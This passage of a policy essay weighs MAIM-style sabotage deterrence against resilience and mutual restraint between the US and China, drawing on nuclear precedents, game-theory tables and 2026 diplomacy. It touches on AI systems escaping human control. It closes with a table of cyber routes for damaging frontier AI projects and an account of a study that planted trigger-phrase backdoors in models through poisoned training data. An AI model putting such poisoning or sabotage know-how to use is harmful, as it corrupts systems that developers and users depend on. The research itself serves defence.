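Abecassis considers the red line the main problem. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a trigger, but Abecassis thinks this is the latest point at which a state could react, especially if recursive self-improvement is fast. He borrows the idea of "breakout" from nuclear policy, where it means the time a state needs to turn a permitted program into a weapon. With AI, that time could be very short, because a system that writes ordinary software might also produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

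Moving the trigger back to the first model capable of such research would not help much. Developers can get closer to automated research without aiming at it, since a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. They can also improve a model after its main training run, by training it further or connecting it to software tools, so a test that finds the model harmless may soon be out of date.

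MAIM's advocates hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular. To make the threat, a state needs to know when its rival has crossed the red line, but it needs the inspections to find out. The state could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or sites unrelated to AI. He notes that states have reason to resist such blackmail, and that any transparency they granted under it would need very careful checking.

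He also doubts that sabotage would do much damage. By his account, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Malware that attacked AI chips would have to work on different types of hardware run by different organizations, and the victim could switch off the power before it spread to most of the chips. In strategy exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, only more slowly. He admits that this is a limited sample.

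Abecassis's sixth condition shows why this technical weakness is also a strategic one. A threat of delay may not deter a government that thinks it could win permanent security or lose everything. Its rival would have to threaten wider punishment, which would make MAIM more dangerous and more like the nuclear standoff its advocates distinguish it from.

He proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers. Other states could monitor these more easily than a change in how a company does research, and a project without enough chips cannot train a frontier model. The policy would aim to prevent advanced AI altogether, and he accepts that this would delay some of its benefits. He also wants researchers to study how states might combine threats with inducements, such as credible promises to share the benefits of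 AI, and how Chinese and American leaders differ in their tolerance of risk.

An earlier red line would do much to meet the first four conditions, but it would make the fifth harder to meet. Leaders would have to risk a war over a chip factory or a half-built data center, years before anyone could identify a dangerous model. Both countries also already have large AI data centers. If the limit were below their present capacity, other states would have to demand that the owners dismantle some of it, and compelling them to do that is harder than deterring new construction.

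These difficulties are smaller if the main powers first agree on the limit and use force only against violators. But that would make Abecassis's revised version of MAIM more like Yudkowsky's ban, and it would face the same political problem. Abecassis asks why states do not already go beyond export controls and use threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, and leaves the question for future research. One plausible answer is that their leaders do not yet believe the danger is great enough. If so, they are unlikely to sign a ban either.

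### Two precedents from the nuclear age

American leaders have twice faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. According to The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay on a personal blog, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favored a preemptive strike while the Soviet Union was developing nuclear weapons. American leaders did not follow this advice because the consequences would have been so extreme.

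Von Neumann and Russell are more useful as separate precedents. Von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, which is the national argument. In the years after the Second World War, Russell wanted the United States to threaten war so that the Soviet Union would accept international control of atomic energy. His position is closer to Yudkowsky's, although Russell relied on one country to impose the agreement.

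The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, so it could have attacked without fear of nuclear retaliation. The Metasophist points out that a country trying to stop a rival's AGI today lacks that advantage, because other countries have nuclear weapons. American leaders did not attack even when they had it, so a rival has good reason to doubt that they would attack now.

The Soviet Union built its bomb and never fought a nuclear war with the United States. This counts against the national case for force, which also rests on the fear of what a rival will do with a new source of power. It is less relevant to Yudkowsky's case, because a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it, whereas he expects a superintelligence to escape everyone's control.

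American planning against China's nuclear program is the closer parallel to sabotaging a rival's AI program. In 1963, the Kennedy administration considered ways to stop China's program and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. Officials under President Lyndon Johnson studied air strikes and covert sabotage the following year. In September 1964, Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

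The United States had an enormous military advantage over China at the time, and China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Even so, the United States chose to accept a Chinese bomb once it could not find a partner for an attack. American analysts also wrongly expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium. It used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plutonium program alone would have left the material for that bomb untouched.

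## The case that sabotage threats would fail

In 1964, President Johnson's advisers had the means to attack China's nuclear program but chose to accept a Chinese bomb. A government watching its rival approach superintelligence might make a similar choice, and the rival might count on that. In the best-known critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney ask whether threats to sabotage AI projects would deter anyone, not whether states should carry out such sabotage. They assume that the United States leads and China makes the threats, though they think much of the logic would apply if the roles were reversed.

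### Seven conditions that nuclear deterrence meets

MAD works because retaliation is almost certain, and Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make it so. They think MAIM fails four and may fail the other three.

| What makes MAD work | Does MAIM have it? | Wildeford and Delaney's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack crosses a clear red line | No | AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously calls for a response |
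| The defender can see the attack coming | No | A rival could hide its work, or work openly while others misjudge how dangerous it is |
| The defender knows who attacked | No | Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Uncertain | Nobody knows whether future AI attacks could break a country's defenses |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain | Sabotage may fail, and the victim may rebuild or move the work |
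| Weapons stay under their owner's control | Uncertain | A warhead is inert, but an AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | No | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

MAIM's proponents have also compared it to nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe MAIM in their abstract as "resembling nuclear mutual assured destruction" (MAD), and in Time they urge Washington to make clear that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja later put more weight on the differences. Under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone, so it does not need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and it does not need to identify an attacker. They add that MAD has succeeded even though events have strained its assumptions, which suggests that deterrence can work even when its conditions are not fully met.

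This reply defeats the attribution objection as Wildeford and Delaney put it. They imagine a swarm of AI attackers that nobody can trace. A commenter who defended MAIM under their article pointed out that MAIM concerns states sabotaging AI projects, not AI systems attacking states. But attribution matters again if the saboteur wants to coerce the builder and not just delay it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also have a good answer on surviving retaliation, with one exception. Sabotaging a Chinese project would not normally prevent China from sabotaging an American one. However, Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then block any sabotage, which would give it a veto over its rival's strategy. MAIM therefore has its own survival condition, which is that the ability to sabotage must last until the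 end of the race, when the builder has its best AI to help with defense.

Preemptive sabotage must be more reliable than nuclear retaliation to work as a deterrent. Even a half-successful nuclear counterattack would destroy cities, a prospect that would deter almost anyone, while half-successful sabotage would only delay a project that may later recover. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the weak security of today's AI labs and the fragility of their supply chains. These weaknesses are real, but a government that took the threat seriously would start fixing them, so the objection still holds.

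The objection about red lines still holds in a weaker form. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, and propose intelligence recursion instead. David Abecassis of MIRI fears that recursion could happen too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They also defend ambiguity, and Delaney supports them with an example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, his later review of the debate. Nobody has defined what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. The example is persuasive, but NATO can track the jet on radar, while an ambiguous threat against automated research would have to work without such a dependable way to detect violations.

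Visibility into rival projects is therefore the more basic problem, as an AI Frontiers article argued. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility endangers any race to superintelligence, but this doesn't help a government decide when to act. Barnett and Scher are more hopeful because they think states could get better at both observing rival projects and sabotaging them.

The two remaining conditions are less of a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja expect other states to intervene partly because a builder might lose control of its AI, so that danger strengthens the motive for sabotage. On mutual understanding, they note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930, and they expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. Norms may well change, but MAD took hold after everyone had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, whereas states would have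 to accept MAIM before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

### When stopping costs as much as being stopped

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a simpler objection that does not depend on any comparison with MAD. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that halts its AI development ends up essentially as badly off as one that suffers a MAIM attack, because both lose their programs. The threat therefore gives a state little reason to halt.

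Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values winning the race at 100 and having no program at 0. It expects sabotage to stop its project nine times in ten.

| Assumption | Expected value of racing | Value of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs the builder only its program | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 0 | Race |
| Same, but sabotage works 99 times in 100 | 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 | 0 | Race |
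| Sabotage works nine times in ten and costs the builder a further 20 | 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 | 0 | Stop |
| Sabotage costs only the program, but the rival will stop if the builder does, which the builder values at 15 | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 15 | Stop |

If the builder would lose only its program to sabotage, more effective sabotage makes racing less attractive but never worse than stopping. If sabotage would cause any further loss, its reliability matters a great deal. When sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, the further loss must exceed about 11 before stopping becomes the better choice. When it succeeds 99 times in 100, the loss need only exceed about 1.

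Mueller notes in his chapter of the Perry World House collection that deterrence by denial also depends on the attack being expensive. If an attempt costs almost nothing, a state has little reason to refrain even when its chance of success is tiny. He is writing about attacks on AI projects, but the same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows formally why a cost that a state cannot avoid does not deter it. It compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff in which one side considers a disarming first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike succeeds, D the cost of disaster if it fails, and I the cost of launching it. If waiting preserves the status quo, which the model values at about zero, the attacker strikes only when the prize is worth more than

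$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

For example, if the strike has an even chance of success and costs 10 to launch, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the prize needed to justify the strike from 120 to 1,020. The fear of disaster deters the attacker. In the paper's AGI race, however, a builder that loses control of its AI ruins the other state too. A state that holds back still faces that disaster, so D does not affect its decision, however large it is. Likewise, the loss of its AI program does not affect a government's decision if it expects to lose the program whether it races or stops.

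The two losses are unlikely to be equal in practice. A state that builds data centers and then loses them to an attack has spent money it would have saved by never starting a superintelligence project. An attack might also damage the rest of its AI industry or lead to a wider conflict. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that stopping has a political drawback, because American politicians might portray a negotiated slowdown as giving in to blackmail. The RAND objection is therefore stronger for a government that has already paid for its data centers than for one still deciding whether to build them.

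Stopping is also worth more to a state if its rival stops too. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, a small threat might be enough to persuade a state to stop, but the main reason for stopping would be the promise of reciprocal restraint.

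Hendrycks and Khoja answer that gradual pressure could still steer a determined government toward a less dangerous method, which avoids part of the RAND objection. Suppose fully automated research is worth 10 to the builder and slower research under human direction is worth 7. A threat aimed only at automated research has to reduce the value of that research by a little more than 3 to make the slower method preferable, but it doesn't have to make racing worse than giving up.

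Graduated pressure is meant to push a builder from full automation to a slower method that keeps people involved. It works only if the saboteur can tell the two methods apart from outside and the builder believes the slower one is safe from attack. The second condition may be harder to meet, because a rival that fears American dominance has reason to attack any project that might produce it, even one that proceeds carefully. The slower method may also lead back to full automation as general-purpose models improve. Graduated pressure could therefore delay full automation and keep people involved for longer, which has some value if the main danger is loss of control but does less for a rival that mainly fears the builder will succeed.

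### Deterring the saboteur

Even if sabotage would hurt the builder enough to deter it, the builder must also believe that its rival would carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney call this the biggest problem with MAIM's threats, because the builder can make threats too. If Washington threatened severe retaliation, possibly even a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, Beijing might decide that an American superintelligence was the smaller risk.

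They suggest that the United States could adopt this as a strategy by committing in advance to massive retaliation, strengthening its AI projects against attack, and concealing their progress. They admit this would be risky, but doubt it would be obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The commenter who defended MAIM called the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and agreed that a state could plausibly use it to escape MAIM, though doing so would reduce stability.

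Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible, even leaving aside how the state building the AI would respond. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a serious problem for a plan to destroy an entire AI industry by force, but stopping one training run would require hitting far fewer targets, and a cyberattack would not require missiles.

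Mueller's analysis helps explain why threats of more severe attacks are less credible. A large missile attack on American data centers could not be anonymous, and both sides' nuclear arsenals do much to discourage one. Below some threshold, which neither side knows exactly, a nuclear response becomes very unlikely. It is also hard to deter a state with threats of retaliation if it expects its attack to remain secret. The problem for MAIM is that attacks small or subtle enough to hide may also do less damage. A builder can easily believe that its rival would carry out minor cyber sabotage, but may be willing to tolerate it. The destruction of its data centers would be a more frightening threat, but the builder has more reason to doubt that its rival would carry it out.

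One of Mueller's observations counts in favor of MAIM. A state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own AI program to stop a stronger rival's. If China were far behind, then, an American threat to sabotage Chinese AI in return would not frighten it much. Washington would have to threaten something outside AI, and Mueller notes that such a threat may be harder to believe if it means escalating. The weaker side's threat of sabotage is therefore more credible than it looks at first.

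A gradual campaign might also show that the saboteur is serious. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might dismiss another one. Cyberattacks followed by more damaging sabotage would be harder to dismiss. The gradual pace would also give the United States time to negotiate, or to strengthen its defenses and prepare to retaliate.

Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits a bid for total dominance, and that the threat is self-defense. This argument might help a government justify sabotage to its allies and public. But it would ease the saboteur's fear of retaliation only if the victim accepted it, and Americans are unlikely to regard an attack on one of their companies as Chinese self-defense.

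### Whether a small lead could bring domination

All of these threats depend on the prize being enormous, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt. When they wrote, they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States and that both countries were improving at a pace others could absorb. Without a sudden jump, neither country may ever gain a large lead. China could also steal an American model, and either country could protect enough of its nuclear arsenal to retaliate.

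Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of months could grow quickly if the leader automated AI research first. The commenter on Wildeford's article argued more carefully that the gap between a state's AI and its rival's is the threat, so there would be less reason for sabotage if everyone were confident that the gap would stay small. By that reasoning, stealing the model weights is a kind of MAIM attack, because it narrows the gap. But Delaney notes that China has less compute, so it might fall behind even with a stolen copy of the same model.

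A gap in AI may not quickly become a gap in military power. Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, argues that even superintelligence would probably not let a country safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His example is North Korea. Its population is about 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has an enormous advantage in wealth and conventional weapons, but this has not given it much power to coerce North Korea.

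To escape this situation, a state with superintelligence would have to destroy or block nearly every warhead its rival could use. Fearon thinks the rival would have many countermeasures. It could isolate its command systems from outside networks, add decoys, or move its launchers according to coin flips that no computer could predict. If missile defense became nearly perfect, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. The attacker could not rehearse the complete operation, so it could not be confident it would work. Any new weapon would also have to pass through factories, testing and military training, however quickly an AI designed it.

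Mazarr adds that superintelligence will probably arrive unevenly, with large gains in some fields and slow progress in others. Many of its discoveries would need years of validation or manufacturing before they changed the balance of power. If so, there might never be a moment when one country's lead became absolute.

These are strong arguments against expecting conquest soon after an AI breakthrough, but they are weaker against other kinds of harm. Fearon grants that a one-sided advantage in cyberattacks could greatly help conventional forces, at least in the short run, and says he does not know whether such an advantage is realistic. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own initiative. His argument therefore barely addresses MAIM's other motive, the fear that a builder will lose control of its AI.

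### Whether leaders would believe it

Mueller thinks stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it really is or what it would do. Chinese leaders who expect American domination may attack even if Fearon is right, while leaders who find domination far-fetched may wait until it is too late if he is wrong.

For now, the second case looks closer to the truth. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. By most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could watch American projects closely and still misjudge what they were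 about to produce. Mueller also raises the possibility that China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the result and use it better, in which case sabotage would harm a project China hoped to learn from.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that analysts in both countries already understand the danger. They may be right about the analysts, but before ordering an attack, political leaders would have to trust a prediction about an unprecedented technology enough to risk a war over it. Governments treat large training runs as ordinary business, and Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM requires governments to start treating them as acts of war.

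Deterrence might still fail if both governments became convinced that superintelligence brings domination. China would have a stronger reason to sabotage American projects, which would make its threat more credible, but the United States would also have a stronger reason to continue them. In the example above, doubling the value of winning from 100 to 200 also doubles the further loss that sabotage must inflict, from about 11 to about 22.

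### How the objections add up

Readers can use Delaney's review to see which parts of MAIM these objections attack. He estimates the probability of each of his three claims, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| MAIM's claim | Delaney's estimate | Main objections to it |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear deterrence may survive; the gap may stay small; Chinese leaders may not believe the prediction |
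| China will then act against American AI projects | About 60% | Red lines and rival progress are unclear; China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Sabotage may not work; American leaders may think China is bluffing; stopping may cost as much as being sabotaged |

Multiplying the three estimates gives a probability of about 25 percent. That is quite high for someone who helped write *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, though it is consistent with the "probably" in the title. The estimates are personal judgments, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

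Delaney's definitions make the total harder to interpret. He counts the second claim as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. If the threat alone persuaded the United States not to race, there would be no attacks, and the claim would count as false even though deterrence had worked. A six-month delay is also much easier to achieve than preventing superintelligence for years. His figure is therefore better read as a rough estimate of how likely Chinese sabotage is to matter, which leaves open whether the result would be stable.

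A low probability also doesn't settle whether governments should try to make MAIM work. Delaney thinks that depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how valuable a future shared with China would be compared with one dominated by the United States. People who disagree about these questions could accept all his estimates and still give opposite advice. A supporter of MAIM might leave American AI projects short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see into them and stop them without missiles. Someone who preferred an American lead would harden the data centers and spread training across many sites.

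## The case for resilience and mutual restraint instead

Some strategists who want neither an American sprint nor a standoff based on sabotage also favor hardened data centers and dispersed training. They want to make attacks on AI projects less useful, so that governments have less reason to consider attacking. RAND researchers have published two versions of this position. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller propose steps the United States could take without China's agreement, while Michael Mazarr wants both governments to make promises.

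### Riding out the transition to AGI

In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb a first strike and still retaliate. In the 1950s, many American bombers sat on a few airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed them. Submarines and missiles in reinforced silos later made such an attack far less promising. They also gave leaders time to check whether a warning of incoming missiles was real.

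In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They worry that belief in a first-mover advantage will drive an all-out race. They propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would disrupt less of the country's technological progress, and developing ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled military capabilities, which could otherwise lead to aggression and escalation. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep American leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

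According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the plan's resilience measures include hardening and dispersing infrastructure, building in redundancy and protecting key staff. Two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, would help the government spot military threats and respond to them quickly.

Countermeasures can substitute for sabotage. Suppose China's AI were about to find a way to track American submarines. Under MAIM, the United States would have to stop the AI project before it made the discovery. Under Rideout, the United States could let the project continue and respond to the tracking method, perhaps with decoys or by relying more on other nuclear forces.

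The reviewer sees a contradiction in Rideout, which doubts that a state could tell when a rival was close to AGI but expects American intelligence to notice dangerous military uses of AI in time to counter them. The contradiction is smaller than it looks for physical weapons, because they have to be tested, produced and deployed. But it is serious for cyberweapons, which might leave no visible trace before their first use.

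The reviewer also argues that a missile stays the same in its silo, but AI might improve itself so quickly that riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. Rideout is therefore a much better plan if a rival's lead takes years to become military power than if it takes weeks.

### Mazarr's proposal

Under Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to use attacks to stop the progress of each other's AI projects. The United States could make this official doctrine and be more open about its posture. It would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so as not to seem intent on subjugating others. The two countries could work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

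Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and American strategists still argue about how much to believe it. He sees a pledge as a starting point for further confidence-building measures, and he pairs it with three policies that don't depend on trust. The United States would gather as much intelligence as possible on Chinese and other AI programs, keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society more resilient.

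He considers resilience the most important of these. Part of it would protect the AI industry through concealment, dispersal, redundancy and active defenses against hackers and missiles. The rest would prepare the whole country for AI-related emergencies through much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and practice in running essential systems when some of their technology has failed.

Mazarr prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with the harm along the way coming from separate incidents. A criminal might design a pathogen, hackers might attack a power grid, or a model might cause damage that nobody intended. Wrecking a Chinese data center would do little about most of these. A standing threat to do so would also make each government scrutinize the other's research for signs of a breakthrough, creating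 what he and two RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

His plan still includes a threat of retaliation. He wants the United States to be able to respond with a wide range of tools, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. An attack would trigger this response, rather than a level of AI progress as under MAIM. An open attack is much easier to recognize, although covert sabotage may still look like an accident.

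Some parts of the plan conflict. Concealing American AI facilities would protect them but make American assurances harder for China to check, because a hidden data center might be a backup or a secret superintelligence project. Similarly, if both countries invest enough to be sure they don't fall behind, each may see the other's spending as an attempt to get ahead.

The case for restraint is stronger if coming second is tolerable. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, argues that AI accidents and misuse may become routine, and that countries should judge AI by its benefits minus the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI brings a country benefits of 10 a year. The first country to build it loses 6 of those each year to accidents and misuse, while a rival that builds it two years later loses only 3. The rival's total net gains overtake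 the leader's during the leader's fifth year with AGI.

A government that believed this would have less reason to sabotage the leader. But the calculation assumes that the leader won't use its two-year head start to hold the rival back, and MAIM's advocates fear that it will.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments have begun to try some of what Mazarr recommends. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials thought the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That prospect is a good reason for Washington to take part, but it may make Beijing cautious, since a saboteur would want to know about the same vulnerabilities.

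When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. China's State Council called the same arrangement an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

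On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. The report adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

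Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

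It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The talks have produced some of the cooperation on shared dangers that Mazarr wants, but no public promise by either country to leave the other's AI projects alone. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If a Chinese model escaped control and attacked American computers, Beijing could tell Washington that it had not ordered the attack. Washington could more easily decide whether to believe this if the officials involved already knew each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis.

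### Whether hardening calms a rival or alarms it

MAIM's advocates consider much of this hardening dangerous, because they want both sides to stay exposed to sabotage. The nuclear parallel is missile defense, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A country with a nationwide defense might attack first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left.

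Supporters of resilience compare hardening to the silos and submarines that protect a country's ability to retaliate and so reduce the gain from striking first. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview about AI, called this "second-strike capability" the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic because it requires each side to remain able to disable the other's AI.

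The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty made room for both resilience and mutual restraint. As signed, it banned nationwide missile defenses but allowed each country to defend its capital and one field of missile silos. Negotiators could treat silos differently from cities because they are in different places. A similar distinction is harder to draw for data centers, since the same one may serve a country's hospitals and host a project that its rivals fear.

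Hardening resembles nationwide missile defense if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage before rivals could catch up or find countermeasures, and if fear of sabotage is what holds the builder back. Removing that fear changes little if the builder would race anyway. Hardening is more like a missile silo if advantages arrive slowly, both countries stay roughly level, and the main danger is that one of them sees an easy chance to cripple the other.

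The comparison to missile silos is still imperfect, because a missile that survives an attack can be used to strike back, while a data center that survives can only keep running. Hardening AI therefore deters by denial, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed, and any threat of retaliation has to come from other weapons.

A rival's reaction depends heavily on how much it expects to lose if the project succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker expects 20 units of harm to itself from cyber sabotage, mostly from the risk of retaliation, and 60 from a missile strike. Sabotage stops an unprotected project six times in ten but a hardened one only once in ten. Missiles stop either kind nine times in ten.

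| Rival's expected loss if the project succeeds | Value of sabotage before hardening | Value of sabotage after hardening | Value of a missile strike | Effect of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 × 50 − 20 = 10 | 0.1 × 50 − 20 = −15 | 0.9 × 50 − 60 = −15 | The rival gives up on attacking |
| 100 | 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 | 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 | 0.9 × 100 − 60 = 30 | The rival switches from sabotage to missiles |

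A rival that expects to lose 50 would hold back from a missile strike, as Mazarr hopes, but one that expects to lose 100 would launch one, as Hendrycks fears. The threat of retaliation, which Mazarr emphasizes, could deter the second rival too. If it raised the cost of a strike from 60 to 95, the strike would be worth −5 to that rival.

The numbers do not account for timing. Hardening takes years, and a frightened rival has a reason to attack before the work is finished. *Analytical Evaluation Report* also warns that Beijing might see American hardening as preparation for a breakout. Hardening is therefore safest if both countries start early, while neither believes the other is close to a decisive breakthrough.

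### Protecting ordinary services without protecting a race

The dispute would be much easier to settle if a country could protect its everyday AI services while leaving any bid for superintelligence exposed. Everyday services increasingly need that protection. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), finds that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks.

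Some forms of resilience have little to do with the AI race. For example, preparing a hospital to keep treating patients when its AI system fails does not help anyone hide a training run. Jackson argues that resilience depends less on how developers build models than on how people use them, and compares it to civil defense. He also argues that it could help a country in every part of the AI competition, including the race to AGI. Even so, rivals have much less reason to fear this kind of preparation in hospitals than the construction of bombproof data centers.

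Data centers are harder to divide into safe and dangerous ones. Fully automated AI research, or intelligence recursion, would consist largely of running many copies of a finished model, which is also what data centers do to serve customers. A government that hardened its data centers to keep public services running would also protect sites where this research could happen.

The same problem affects staff and suppliers. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, recommends that if AI development turns out to be a sprint to AGI, the United States should protect key people and facilities, such as the plant in Spruce Pine that produces ultra-pure quartz for making chips. It also recommends hoarding advanced chips and taking "active measures to stunt" China's progress toward AGI. Frelinger and Mueller might want the same plant guarded for defensive reasons. China could not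 tell the two motives apart by looking at the guards, so it would have to judge by what else the United States was doing.

One compromise is to spread essential services across many smaller, well-protected sites and leave the largest training clusters more exposed. Rivals would need a way to check that nobody had moved the dangerous work to the protected sites. The companies that own the large clusters would also object, because many of the defenses they would give up against foreign intelligence agencies also protect them from criminals and terrorists.

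## How a frontier AI project could be damaged by cyber means

Supporters and opponents of hardening both assume that a capable state could seriously damage a frontier AI project by attacking its computers. The extent of the damage depends on which part of the project the attacker reaches.

| Part of the project | Access an attacker needs | Plausible damage | How soon staff would notice | Repair |
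|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | For public text, only the ability to publish online; for private data, a way into the developer's systems | A hidden flaw that appears only in response to a chosen phrase | Perhaps never, unless they look for it | Filter the data, then train further or start again |
| Code and checkpoints | An account on the developer's network, or control of software it installs | A slower run, a weaker model or lost work | Minutes for a crash; days or longer for quiet errors | Undo the change and resume from a clean checkpoint |
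| Chips and their built-in software | A compromised supplier, or control of the systems that manage the servers | Wrong calculations or dead servers | Immediately for dead servers; much later for wrong calculations | Reinstall the software or replace the parts |
| Power and cooling | The control systems of the site or its electricity supplier | A halted run or, at worst, wrecked equipment | Immediately | Restart within hours, or wait months for parts |

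An insider can provide the access needed in any of these rows. Most of the evidence about damage and repair comes from accidents, because large training runs often break down and some companies publish records of what failed.

### Poisoning the training data

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, so an attacker can try to corrupt a model without breaking into anything. The attacker publishes misleading pages and hopes that the developer collects them. Researchers call this data poisoning.

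In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest test of training-data poisoning up to that time (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, to find out whether larger models take more poisoned documents to compromise. Larger models normally learn from more text, so the biggest received 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until it met the trigger and produced gibberish afterward.

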